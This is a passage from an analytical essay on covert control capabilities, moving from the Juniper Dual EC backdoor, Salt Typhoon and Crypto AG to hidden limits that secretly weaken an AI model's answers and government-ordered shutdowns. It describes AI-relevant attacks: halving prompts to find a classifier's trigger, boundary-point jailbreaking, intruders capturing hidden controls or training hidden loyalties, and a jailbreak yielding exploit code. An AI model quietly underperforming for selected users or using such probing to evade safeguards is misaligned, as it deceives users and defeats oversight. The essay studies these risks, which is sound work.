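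Dual EC uses two public points on a mathematical curve, P and Q. At each step it takes a secret number s, releases most of sQ as its random output, and uses sP to make the next secret number. Anyone who knows a number d such that P = dQ can multiply the output by d to get the generator's next secret number, because sP = d(sQ), and then predict the numbers that follow. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, described this weakness in 2007. Someone who chose Q with the weakness in mind could know d, but anyone else would have to solve a problem that mathematicians believe is practically impossible.

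Juniper replaced the standard Q with one of its own but has never explained how it chose that value. It also intended to pass Dual EC's output through a second generator, which would have blocked the attack. In *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues took apart dozens of versions of the software and found that, because of a coding error, the second generator never ran in the default settings. The release that introduced this error also lengthened the random numbers that the devices sent in the open, which gave an eavesdropper enough output to work with. From 2008, anyone who knew d for Juniper's Q could have read some of its customers' encrypted traffic, though outsiders do not know whether anyone did.

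In 2012 an intruder got into Juniper's source code and replaced Q with a different point, changing only a few constants. If anyone had been able to decrypt the traffic before, they lost that ability, and whoever knew d for the new point gained it. Juniper distributed the altered software to its customers for more than three years. In December 2015 it announced that an internal review had found unauthorised code.

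Testing the devices' output could not have revealed the swap, because the numbers still looked random to anyone who did not know d. Juniper did not know about it either. In September 2013, after documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had deliberately weakened Dual EC, Juniper reassured its customers that it used its own Q and a second generator. By then its devices contained the intruder's Q, and the second generator was still not running.

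To check that the attack worked, Checkoway and colleagues bought a Juniper device, installed a Q for which they knew d, and decrypted connections they had recorded. This does not prove that the intruder did the same. The US government was among Juniper's customers, but the public still does not know who the intruder was, whose traffic they wanted or how much of it they read.

Checkoway and colleagues consider the 2008 design more important than the 2012 break-in. Adding a secret way into a program usually takes many invasive changes, which somebody may notice. Juniper's design let the intruder do it by changing only a few constants. Of these cases, this one most clearly supports the claim that building a capability raises the risk of capture, even if Juniper's engineers never meant to build a way in.

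### Nobody but us

American officials had long hoped for weaknesses that only their own side could use. The NSA calls these NOBUS, short for "nobody but us". In 1993 the agency introduced the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls but let the government recover the keys. Two government agencies would each hold part of every chip's key, so neither could decrypt a call alone.

The history of the Clipper chip gives some support to the hope that outsiders can be kept from taking over such a control. *Security Is Not Enough* (Monteiro, 2026) notes that nobody found a flaw that exposed the encrypted data. In 1994, Blaze found a way for users to defeat the government's access, but the main opposition came from people worried about innovation and from companies that expected foreign customers to avoid a product the US government could unlock.

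A NOBUS ("nobody but us") weakness can be designed mathematically so that only someone with a secret key can exploit it. But its owner must also keep that key secret and stop anyone from altering the weakness to accept a different key. Juniper's intruder made such an alteration, so they never needed to steal or work out the original key.

### Salt Typhoon and the wiretap systems

Salt Typhoon is a hacking group that American officials link to China's Ministry of State Security. In a joint statement in November 2024, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said that hackers affiliated with China had broken into several telecommunications companies. The hackers had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. They had also copied information that law enforcement had requested under court orders.

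According to ComplexDiscovery, a legal-technology site, Salt Typhoon reached the wiretap systems that American carriers maintain under the 1994 law on telephone networks. The intrusions ran from 2019 to 2024, and in at least one case the hackers had access for three years before anyone detected them. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) counts at least nine major American providers among the victims, including Verizon and AT&T. The hackers targeted the phones of leading politicians, including Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate.

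SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) reports that hundreds of companies were affected in total. T-Mobile avoided the worst because it detected the intrusion early. Its security chief and three colleagues went to a data centre in Washington state and cut the cable of a compromised system.

The wiretap systems may not have been the hackers' main target. According to Fortune (2024), officials thought in December 2024 that the hackers wanted broad access to the country's telecommunications, not just data about surveillance. The joint statement also describes the hackers copying wiretap information, not starting taps of their own. Salt Typhoon is therefore a weaker example of capture than the Greek case, and much of the harm could have happened even if the carriers had never had wiretap systems. But the copied information was still valuable, because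 a foreign intelligence service that learns which numbers the FBI is watching can work out which of its agents are in danger.

On 17 February 2026, the FBI began investigating unusual activity in an unclassified system that stores records of whom surveillance targets call and who calls them. Nextgov's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter, who said the breach had exposed the phone numbers of people the bureau was monitoring. The Justice Department told Congress that the breach was a "major incident", a formal category under federal security law. Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) adds that the bureau uses the affected networks to manage wiretaps and other surveillance. Investigators suspected Salt Typhoon, but the news site SOFX reported that officials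 had not formally named any group.

In August 2026 a bipartisan House of Representatives report described how Chinese companies had kept a presence in American networks (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese carriers never left US networks, House report says*). *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that three state-owned carriers still had equipment, data-centre space and network connections in the US, and that one of their networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. Chinese experts rejected the House report as lacking technical evidence, according to *US Congress 'Salt Typhoon' report politicizes cybersecurity, lacks technical evidence* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Internet traffic can cross a network without the network's owner knowing what it is for, so the routes alone do not show that the carriers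 took part in Salt Typhoon's operations.

American officials had some warning. Gallagher reports that a June 2022 study commissioned by CISA described "major structural vulnerabilities" in the country's phone networks, and that CISA then withheld it for four years. Senator Ron Wyden is probably too confident in arguing that publishing it would have given Congress time to impose security standards and prevent the hacks. By ComplexDiscovery's dates, the intrusions had begun three years before the study. Former officials told Gallagher that the hackers used one of the weaknesses it identified for early reconnaissance, but not to get into the networks.

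It is still unclear how much the hackers took or whether the carriers have removed them all. In December 2024, officials did not know how many victims there were. In February 2026, Michael Machtinger, an FBI cyber official, said the threat was "still very much ongoing".

### "Keys Under Doormats"

Months before Juniper's announcement, fifteen computer scientists and security specialists, including Schneier, argued in *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) that governments could not get exceptional access to the world's encrypted messages and devices without creating serious new risks for everyone.

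Part of their argument is about encryption keys. Many messaging services create a new key for each session and then delete it, a practice called forward secrecy, so a thief who breaks in today cannot read last year's messages. If the police must be able to read a year of old messages, somebody has to keep a way to decrypt them, and a thief who finds it can read them all.

Whoever holds the keys that give police access becomes an attractive target. Security engineers usually protect their most valuable keys by storing them offline or splitting them among several people, but the police want access quickly, which makes both precautions impractical. Abelson and colleagues also point to a break-in at Google in which Chinese agents reached a database of surveillance targets, presumably to find out which of their own people the Americans were watching.

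Complexity adds to the danger because each new feature can interact with the others in ways its designers did not expect. Secrecy makes the resulting flaws harder to find. The police normally use exceptional access without the target's knowledge, which limits how thoroughly others can test it. When the NSA tested telephone switches built for mandatory wiretapping, it found security problems in every one submitted.

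James Comey, then director of the FBI, reasonably answered that companies should plan for lawful access when they designed their products, because this would be safer than improvising once the police arrived with a warrant. Abelson and colleagues replied that officials had not said precisely what they wanted built, so nobody could check whether it would be safe. They asked legislators to reject any proposal that lacked concrete technical requirements.

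The NSA's tests are strong evidence that wiretapping functions tend to have flaws, but they do not show how often outsiders exploit those flaws. Abelson and colleagues wrote of "a small but troubling number of cases". A botched update exposed the Greek capture, so others have probably gone unnoticed. A company cannot use the known cases to estimate how likely its own control is to be captured in a given year.

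### Is security the whole objection?

Officials used to present encryption as a conflict between privacy and security. Critics of exceptional access, especially Susan Landau, who co-wrote "Keys Under Doormats", recast it as a conflict between two kinds of security, because a way in for the police may also let in criminals and spies. Monteiro thinks this argument was valuable and politically effective but leaves out part of what is wrong with exceptional access.

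Researchers are trying to solve the security problem. The computer scientist Stefan Savage has proposed a phone that stores its own unlocking key. To get the key, the police would need to hold the phone for a set period and have the manufacturer's cooperation, and the phone would show its owner a notice. Another team has proposed encryption that anyone could break, but only by spending at least hundreds of millions of dollars up front and then at least about a thousand dollars per message. A third proposal would allow decryption only if information about each interception were published in a public ledger. Researchers on both sides agree that none of these systems is ready for general use. If one of them worked, people who had objected only on security grounds would have no remaining objection.

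Monteiro also imagines a government that requires every phone to store an unlocking key but stops the police from buying hacking tools. Storing the key would make phones less secure, but ending the purchases could make them more secure, because police spending supports a market in which companies profit from keeping flaws secret. If the gain outweighed the loss, someone who cared only about security would have to call the package an improvement in privacy, even though the state now had a way into every phone.

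Outsiders can steal phone-unlocking tools too. In 2017 intruders took 900 gigabytes of data from Cellebrite, a company that sells these tools to the police. When the FBI used a contractor to open the San Bernardino gunman's iPhone, it avoided creating a new target for intruders at Apple, but it supported an industry that intruders also target.

Monteiro's last example is Apple's abandoned photo scanner. Several of the researchers who wrote "Keys Under Doormats" opposed it, but they did not claim it was less secure than scanning photos on a company's servers. They objected most strongly to searching everyone's private data all the time without suspicion, which they said "crosses a red line". That objection would apply even if no outsider could tamper with the scanner.

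Monteiro's criticism applies to covert control in general, though Monteiro does not offer a fuller theory of privacy or endorse any of the access proposals. Even if engineers could make a hidden control impossible to take over, using it as intended would still deceive someone. The proposed protections are also hard to reconcile with covert control, because Savage's notice and the public ledger both work by giving up some secrecy.

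### How far the lesson carries to AI

The Greek, Juniper and Salt Typhoon cases all involved telephone or network equipment, so they apply to AI only by analogy. An intruder who gained access to a hidden limit like the one Anthropic announced for Fable 5 could switch it on for new targets, as the Greek intruders did with the wiretap function. The intruder could also replace one component, as happened at Juniper, and leave the provider running a control that served someone else. Or the intruder could read the records of flagged requests to learn which customers were doing sensitive work. A visible fallback does not remove this last risk, because the provider still has to flag the requests.

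Stealing the tool would usually achieve less than taking it over. A steering vector does nothing until someone applies it to a suitable model, unlike a stolen decryption key, which can open recorded messages anywhere. A thief would have to get into the live service to affect the provider's customers. A stolen classifier would be more useful, because the thief could practise rewording dangerous requests until the classifier no longer caught them.

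An intruder who can change the live service may not need a hidden control, because they could rewrite the system prompt, as somebody at xAI did with Grok's. In the Juniper case, the existing weakness let the intruder get around encryption that would otherwise have kept them out. An AI provider's customers usually have no such protection from the provider, whose computers must read their requests to answer them. A hidden control therefore probably adds less to the risk of capture at an AI company than at a well-encrypted messaging service.

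A hidden control helps an intruder avoid detection, because crude changes attract attention. Grok's users noticed the change to its prompt within a day, and Anthropic's first prototypes visibly damaged the model's reasoning. The provider's engineers will already have fixed such problems in a finished control. Staff also expect the control to treat some requests differently, so they may overlook an added rule, whereas they would have questioned an unfamiliar program. Vodafone had undelivered text messages to investigate, but a poor answer from a model has many innocent explanations, so customers are unlikely to expose the intruder.

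AI companies have an advantage over telephone carriers because they replace their models often, and an update can break an intruder's work. This happened in one of the Greek exchanges, where a routine upgrade in February 2005 destroyed the hidden software before anyone knew it was there. But while a wiretap leaves the conversation unchanged, an intruder who captured an AI control could alter the model's answers and put faulty code or slanted advice into a customer's work. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) discuss the related danger that attackers could train a hidden loyalty into the model itself.

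An AI company can also delete a control it no longer needs, whereas American carriers are legally required to keep their ability to wiretap. Vodafone Greece was not using its interception function when the intruders found it, so the company ran the risk of capture for no benefit. The same would be true of an AI company that stopped using a hidden limit but kept the code ready to run.

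## What secrecy adds to the risk, and when it is justified

Even when everyone knows about a control, its owners can reuse it and outsiders can capture it. Salt Typhoon, for example, reached American wiretap systems that were publicly known. We can see what secrecy adds by comparing cases that differ only in who knows about the control.

### One limit in three versions

A hypothetical AI company does not want its model to help people build armed drones, so the model gives a deliberately weaker answer when a classifier flags a request. The classifier mistakenly flags a request from Hana, an engineer who designs crop-spraying drones. Three versions of this case differ only in what the company discloses. In the first, the company notifies her that the limit applied. In the second, it says in a published policy that it weakens some answers about drones, but it doesn't tell users when it does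 so. In the third, nobody outside the company knows about the limit.

| | Notice each time | Published policy, no notice | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | Can rephrase, appeal or use another product | Can avoid the product for drone work, but can't tell which answers to distrust | Relies on the weak answer, or blames the model or herself |
| The public | Can debate the rule and count reported mistakes | Can debate the rule, but sees little of how the company applies it | Has nothing to debate unless somebody leaks it |
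| A court | Can examine the decision about Hana | Can review the policy, if it will hear someone who can't prove the policy affected her | Never gets a case |

Moving from the first version to the second harms Hana most, while moving from the second to the third harms the public most. This is because people who know about a limit can at least demand figures or a change, as Anthropic's critics did in June.

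A court's power to act in the second version depends on the country. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court threw out a challenge to Section 702 by five votes to four, because the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who brought it could not show that the government had intercepted their communications or was certain to do so soon. The European Court of Human Rights, however, had allowed people in *Klass v. Germany* (1978) to challenge a secret surveillance law without proving that anyone had used it on them. Both cases concerned governments. A customer suing a company would probably rely on contract or consumer law, and would still need some evidence that the company had given her a worse answer.

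### The publicity test

Immanuel Kant proposed a test for secret policies in an appendix to *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He argued that a policy affecting other people's rights is unjust if announcing it would defeat its purpose or inevitably turn everyone against it. One of his examples is a state that promises to help its allies but plans to break the promise if its own survival is at stake. If it announced this plan, other states would avoid the alliance. Classics of Strategy's *Kant and the Birth of Modern Idealism* connects the test with Kant's more basic principle that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. A state that signs a peace treaty while secretly reserving a pretext for the next war could not want every other state to do the same.

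Kant added that a policy can pass the test and still be unjust, because someone with overwhelming power has no need to hide their plans. The visible limits Anthropic adopted after the reversal, for example, pass the test easily, but this doesn't weaken Jeremy Howard's complaint that Anthropic was keeping the best research tool for itself.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they assumed everyone would know those principles and know that others accepted them. This publicity condition excludes principles that work only while people are unaware of them. Rawls was writing about a society's main institutions, so using his condition to judge a company's product goes further than he did.

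In *Secrets* (1982), the philosopher Sissela Bok saw nothing wrong with secrecy in general, since people need it to protect their privacy and unfinished plans. But she thought people with power over others should have to justify their secrets, because secrecy shields them from criticism. It can also harm their judgement, since a closed group hears fewer objections.

A strict reading of Kant's test would forbid too much, including undercover policing, because an officer who identified himself could not buy drugs from a dealer. But a government can announce that its police sometimes pose as buyers, and the tactic still works. Dennis Thompson generalised this point in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), arguing that a policy may be secret if the decision to keep it secret is itself public, so that citizens and their representatives can debate whether that kind of secret is worth having.

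The first version of the drone limit passes all these tests. The second might satisfy Thompson if the company published its decision not to notify users somewhere people would see it and gave them a real chance to object. Fable 5's hidden limits were a poor attempt at this, because Anthropic mentioned its decision only in the system card, on the day the limits took effect, so the debate came afterwards.

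The third version fails if the company is hiding the limit because customers would leave if they knew. The company might have a better reason, such as not wanting to tell weapon builders which subjects it watches. It could then announce that it secretly weakens some dangerous answers, without naming the subjects. But the public would have little to judge, and customers would doubt answers on every subject. Thompson's test is therefore hardest to apply when even the general policy is sensitive.

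### Mistakes that nobody reports

Users who are notified that they have been flagged can complain if they think it is a mistake, and the company can use their complaints to correct the classifier. Secrecy removes this feedback. It also gives the company less reason to fix mistakes, because customers who don't know they were flagged won't be angry about it. If the company later widens the limit, users may notice only that the model seems worse.

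A company can look for mistakes itself by having staff read a sample of flagged requests. That would catch a recipe that the classifier had mistaken for chemistry. It would help Hana less, because her questions about payload and range might look the same as a weapon builder's, and nobody asks her what her drone is for.

Anthropic expected its hidden limits to flag very few honest requests, so it may have had less need for complaints. In a hypothetical example, a visible safeguard wrongly flags 1,000 requests a day and a hidden one wrongly flags 100. If 95% of the people who see a notice get what they need by rephrasing or going elsewhere, the visible safeguard leaves 50 people worse off, while the hidden one leaves all 100 worse off because they get no notice. If only 80% do, the visible safeguard leaves 200 worse off, twice as many as the hidden one. The two are equal at 90%.

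But the calculation treats all unresolved mistakes as equally bad. A user who gives up after a visible block knows they have lost some time, while one who unknowingly accepts a weak answer may build it into a product. The visible safeguard should also improve as complaints come in. A hidden safeguard may still harm fewer people in its first weeks, roughly the period Anthropic had in mind when it spoke of releasing the model quickly.

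### Suspicion that neither side can settle

Users suspected Anthropic of secretly weakening Claude before the company announced any hidden limits. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) describes the complaints that spread in April. A senior director at the chipmaker AMD wrote that Claude could no longer be trusted with complex engineering, and others posted side-by-side comparisons. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding product, said the company had lowered the default effort Claude puts into an answer because users had complained that it used too much text per task. According to Fortune (2026), many users objected that Anthropic had not drawn attention to the change.

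June's limits therefore made an existing suspicion more reasonable. Suppose a poor answer is twice as likely when a hidden limit applies as when none does. After one poor answer, a user who thought there was a 1% chance of a hidden limit should raise that to about 2%, and would probably still put the answer down to bad luck. A user who already thought there was a 20% chance should raise it to about 33%, and might suspect sabotage.

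Testing the suspicion takes many attempts. Suppose Claude normally succeeds at half of a set of tasks, and a customer wants to know whether it succeeds at only 43% when the work concerns AI research. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, the customer would need about 800 attempts at AI research tasks and 800 at other tasks. Few customers can run that many when one attempt may take hours.

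During the dispute in November, the researcher Xinya Du corrected an experiment on whether Claude was sabotaging AI research. *刚刚，A社否认“投毒AI研究”* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that the gap then shrank to 7%, which was not statistically significant, and that the model had written about a quarter more code. This weakens the accusation, but a small hidden penalty could also produce an insignificant gap. Anthropic cannot easily prove its innocence, because it would have to show that none of its software intervenes anywhere and outsiders cannot inspect all of it, though a trusted auditor might help.

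An undisclosed limit causes no such suspicion until somebody exposes it. Anthropic drew suspicion by being partly open, and another company might conclude that Anthropic should have said nothing. Exposure would do more damage to a company that had stayed silent, since customers would wonder what else it had left out. But a company that thinks exposure is unlikely may still take the risk.

### Crypto AG, a secret that lasted for decades

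The Swiss company Crypto AG sold encryption machines to governments. Its founder, Boris Hagelin, made a handshake deal with American intelligence in 1951. *‘The intelligence coup of the century’* (Miller, 2020) recounts that Hagelin agreed to sell his most sophisticated machines only to countries the United States approved. Other countries got older and weaker models. American officials also considered asking Hagelin to rig machines, but his friend William Friedman, a leading American codebreaker, thought Hagelin would see that as going too far.

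By 1967 Crypto AG was selling an electronic cipher machine whose inner workings the NSA had designed. An NSA analyst had realised that such a machine could appear to produce an endless stream of random characters while repeating itself often enough for the agency to break the code. The company made secure versions for friendly governments and rigged ones for everybody else, so the rigged hardware was a covert control capability. According to Crypto Museum, a Dutch museum of cipher machines, the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, each took half the shares on 12 June 1970. The CIA became the sole owner on 30 June 1994 and kept the company until 2018.

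Miller reports that Crypto AG had more than 120 client countries, while historians Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring put the number at over sixty. At times in the 1980s, its machines accounted for about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. The Americans used them to follow Iran's leaders during the 1979 hostage crisis, and passed information about Argentina's forces to Britain during the Falklands War. They also caught Libyan officials congratulating themselves on the bombing of a Berlin disco in 1986. The Soviet Union and China were suspicious of the company and never bought from it.

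The secret nearly came out several times. In 1992 Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman, who did not know his machines were rigged, and held him for months. The BND allegedly paid a million dollars for his release. Erich Schmidt-Eenboom, a writer on espionage quoted in DW's *US, Germany spied on countries via Swiss firm*, considered the affair one reason the BND withdrew. The operation still lasted another quarter of a century. In February 2020 the Washington Post and the German and Swiss broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed it, using internal CIA and BND histories.

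*Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee, the GPDel, found that the country's foreign intelligence service had learned in autumn 1993 who owned the company and that it exported weak machines. The service did not try to stop the exports, and began collecting technical details so that it could read the messages too. It eventually got reliable access because the Americans agreed to it. The committee concluded that Switzerland therefore shared responsibility for what Crypto AG had done.

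When the Swiss federal police investigated the company after the salesman's arrest, the intelligence service told them it had no sign that foreign agencies were behind the company. The police closed the case in 1995 without identifying the owners. Successive defence ministers did not know who they were either, because only the head of the service and one or two colleagues knew at any one time. In 2017 the director of its successor agency refused to accept a written note on the subject. The GPDel wrote that the service had, without authority, put its own intelligence gathering ahead of a criminal investigation.

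This is strong evidence that secrecy weakens the checks on a capability. Switzerland's police, ministers and oversight committee could not question an operation they did not know about, even though the committee had held hearings on cryptology in 2007 and 2009.

Secrecy may offer some protection, since a government cannot demand a tool it has never heard of and an intruder may not look for one, but other spies learned Crypto AG's secret long before its customers did. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020) notes that the intelligence services of Denmark, Sweden, Germany, the Netherlands and France exchanged details of the weakened encryption so that they could break it. Switzerland was also vulnerable to this kind of trick. Some time between 2002 and 2008, it discovered that another Swiss manufacturer had sold insecure equipment to the federal government and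 two large companies.

The people who ran the operation thought it was worth it. Bobby Ray Inman, a former NSA director, called it a very valuable source on large parts of the world and told Miller, "Do I have any qualms? Zero." The CIA's own history is likely to be biased in the agency's favor, but the GPDel had less reason to flatter anyone, and it knew of specific cases in which Swiss authorities and the army had benefited greatly from the decrypted messages. A reader who thinks those messages helped shorten a war or catch a murderer may reasonably agree with Inman.

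The operation still clearly fails Kant's test, because no government would buy a machine it knew to be rigged. Everybody knows that states spy on one another, so a defender could argue that the general policy was public. That meets Thompson's requirement only if such a vague understanding counts as a public decision. It also doesn't justify the secrecy to the customers, who had no vote in the United States or West Germany, or to the employees who travelled abroad without knowing the risk.

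The GPDel took a less demanding position than Kant. It found that Swiss law allowed the intelligence service to use a company jointly with a foreign agency to spy abroad. But it wanted political leaders to assess the consequences first, including those for the company's staff. Elected ministers would then at least have decided to keep the secret, even if the public never learned of it.

### The case for hiding a safeguard

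Notifying users when a classifier flags their request helps attackers as well as honest users. Suppose one of about 1,000 phrases in a long request triggers the classifier. If the company announces every flag, an attacker can send half the phrases, see whether a notice appears, and keep halving whichever set contains the trigger until they find it, which takes at most ten attempts. Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute have automated a more sophisticated search, called boundary-point jailbreaking, which revises a prompt according to whether the classifier flags it. They used it to find prompts that reliably got past Anthropic's classifiers.

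A hidden limit is much harder for an attacker to detect. If it lowers the success rate from 50% to 43%, the attacker needs hundreds of attempts to learn what one notice would have revealed. Honest users face the same difficulty, so a company cannot use secrecy to slow attackers without also leaving honest users suspicious.

However, a stronger limit is easier to detect. If the success rate falls from 50% to 25%, about 55 attempts of each kind are enough to reveal the difference. A well-funded rival may therefore soon detect any limit strong enough to slow it much. A student with a small budget is more likely to remain deceived.

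Preventing model copying is probably the best justification for concealment in AI. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. When Anthropic closed one account, another replaced it. One of the laboratories, MiniMax, moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Notifying such an opponent would reveal which accounts to abandon. Anthropic said it was developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for copying without making them worse for legitimate customers, but gave no details.

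### Why Anthropic did not hide the biology and cybersecurity limits

The probing argument applies at least as well to biology and cybersecurity, where a successful attacker might kill a great many people or break into a hospital's computers. It should be even stronger in biology, because testing advice on growing a pathogen requires a laboratory, whereas someone can test Claude's advice on training a model by running the code and measuring the result. If resistance to probing had been the deciding reason, Anthropic would have hidden the limits on biology and cybersecurity first.

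Anthropic has not directly explained why it treated AI research differently from biology. Its June statement suggests the reason was time. That would explain why the hidden method was convenient, but not why it was more justified for AI research than for biology.

There is also a good safety reason to disclose limits on biology and cybersecurity answers. A doctor who receives a secretly weakened answer may act on it, and a security engineer may leave a hospital's network vulnerable. If they were told the answer was limited, both would know to look elsewhere. A hidden limit on AI research carries a similar risk, because developers use the same techniques to build safety tests and medical software. Anthropic may have judged mistakes in this area less serious or less common.

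### What separates the acceptable cases

Fraud detection and undercover policing rely on concealment, but usually leave the affected person some way to respond. A bank may not explain why it has stopped a payment, but the customer can see that the money has not arrived. An undercover officer's work often ends in a trial, where the defendant can challenge the evidence. American law generally requires the authorities to notify the named targets of a criminal wiretap within 90 days after it ends, although a judge can postpone the notice.

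When a bank in Britain or the United States reports a customer for suspected money laundering, the law forbids it to tell the customer. This secrecy can hurt innocent people, and many never find out. But legislators adopted the rule in public and can repeal it, which is close to what Thompson had in mind. The banks also did not choose the rule to weaken their competitors.

Fable 5's hidden limits had few of these features. Users could not tell when the limits were applied, and Anthropic did not promise to tell them later. Anthropic made the decision alone, on a subject where it stood to gain from its rivals' difficulties. Disclosure was also workable, since Anthropic was able to announce the limits within days of the backlash. The case for secrecy would have been stronger if Anthropic had first tried a visible limit and shown that attackers were defeating it.

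A company can often tell a customer that it has limited an answer without revealing how it detects abuse, including its classifier and the number of suspicious requests it tolerates. Delaying the notice would reveal less to attackers. With a 30-day delay, an attacker who has to test ten prompts in sequence would need 300 days instead of a few minutes. An attacker with thousands of accounts could test many prompts at once and learn all the results after one delay, so the delay would work better against an amateur than against the laboratories Anthropic accused.

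Secretly weakening answers could harm bystanders even when the targets are those laboratories. Anthropic found that one network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts hid its copying among unrelated customers' requests. Some of those customers may not have known they were using a fraudulent account, and they would have received the weakened answers too.

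## Kill switches and remote shutdown

A provider that distrusts a customer can stop serving them instead of secretly giving them worse answers. "Kill switch" can refer to several ways of cutting off service, which differ in how much the affected person can see.

### Full stops, cut-offs and silent weakening

A full shutdown turns a system off for everyone. Users notice within minutes, and the owner starts losing money at once, so nobody is likely to order one casually. But users see only that the service has stopped, not why, because a technical failure, a government order and a break-in can all produce the same error message.

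A selective cut-off removes access for chosen people, such as one account or everyone in one country. The people affected notice, but others may not, and whoever controls the cut-off can claim it was a fault. If the researchers who examined Newag's trains are right, a selective cut-off made an honest workshop look incompetent.

Silent weakening keeps the service running but makes it worse for selected users, as Anthropic's hidden research limits did. It is the only one of the three that is covert by design. However, a company that can cut off one account already has much of what it needs to weaken that account's service, because both require identifying the account.

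### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to bar every foreign national from both models, including its own foreign employees and foreigners living in the United States. It could not reliably check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. Its older models stayed available.

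The reported trigger was a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. It called administration officials on the Thursday evening, according to an Axios report quoted in *The Once And Future Fable #2* by the blogger thezvi. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

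Anthropic and the White House disagree about what happened on the Friday. A person close to Anthropic said the White House gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, without details of the threat. A senior White House official said the administration imposed export controls only after "begging them for hours to work with us". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke to several senior officials that day, argued that the jailbreak was narrow, and asked for more information.

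Commerce relied on an "is informed" requirement, which lets it privately tell a single company that some of the company's exports now need a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce has often used "is informed" letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but had never issued one this broad. The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did on 16 June.

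Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the order's legal basis novel and uncertain. The Commerce Department cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It also cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered people from every foreign country and identified no such use.

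A more basic question is whether using a model counts as exporting it. American rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Giving a foreign employee the model's weights would probably qualify. But a customer who queries the model never receives the weights, and the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

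Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can copy much of a model's ability by collecting its answers. The Harvard essay responds by comparing those answers to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The rule on releases to foreigners inside the country excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of copying a model should make sharing its answers one.

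The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) was more favourable to the government in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calling the legal framework "facially plausible". He suggested that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled technology. But he also pointed out that export controls had not traditionally covered remote access, which was why the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export law to it. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before Commerce withdrew it.

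### Was the government right to step in?

Anthropic complied but objected that the jailbreak revealed only minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. It argued that no company can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying this standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

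Former White House AI adviser David Sacks defended the order in a statement quoted by thezvi. He wrote that a trusted partner had shown that Fable 5's guardrails could fail, and that Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He added that Anthropic itself had promoted the idea of Mythos as a cyberweapon that needed regulation. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* argues more neutrally that, because Anthropic had judged the version without safeguards too dangerous for general release, an easy way around the safeguards could create a foreseeable national security risk.

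In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless sets out the case that if officials think foreigners might gain dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical merits later.

The later evidence supports Anthropic on the technical question. The company reported that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration of an exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, removing Fable 5 did little to hinder attackers who used this technique. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an interest in the result, but it named the models, so the government could check. Officials could not have known all this on the Friday afternoon, but they could have asked their own technical experts, and there is no public sign that they did.

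The "stop first" argument also depends on how long the stop lasts. In an invented example, each day without the model does 1 unit of harm, and the attack that officials fear would do 1,000. A one-day stop is worthwhile if it has more than a 0.1% chance of preventing the attack, but an 18-day stop needs a chance of more than 1.8%. Officials who act on weak evidence should therefore investigate quickly.

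Critics also complained that no standard governed the decision. Rozenshtein described the order as "a standardless export letter" and noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. Just Security warned that private, one-off directives leave the industry and the public uninformed about the threat. Anthropic conceded that AI companies had no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak and that governments had no agreed way to decide when to act. It proposed a scale based on how much ability a jailbreak adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find.

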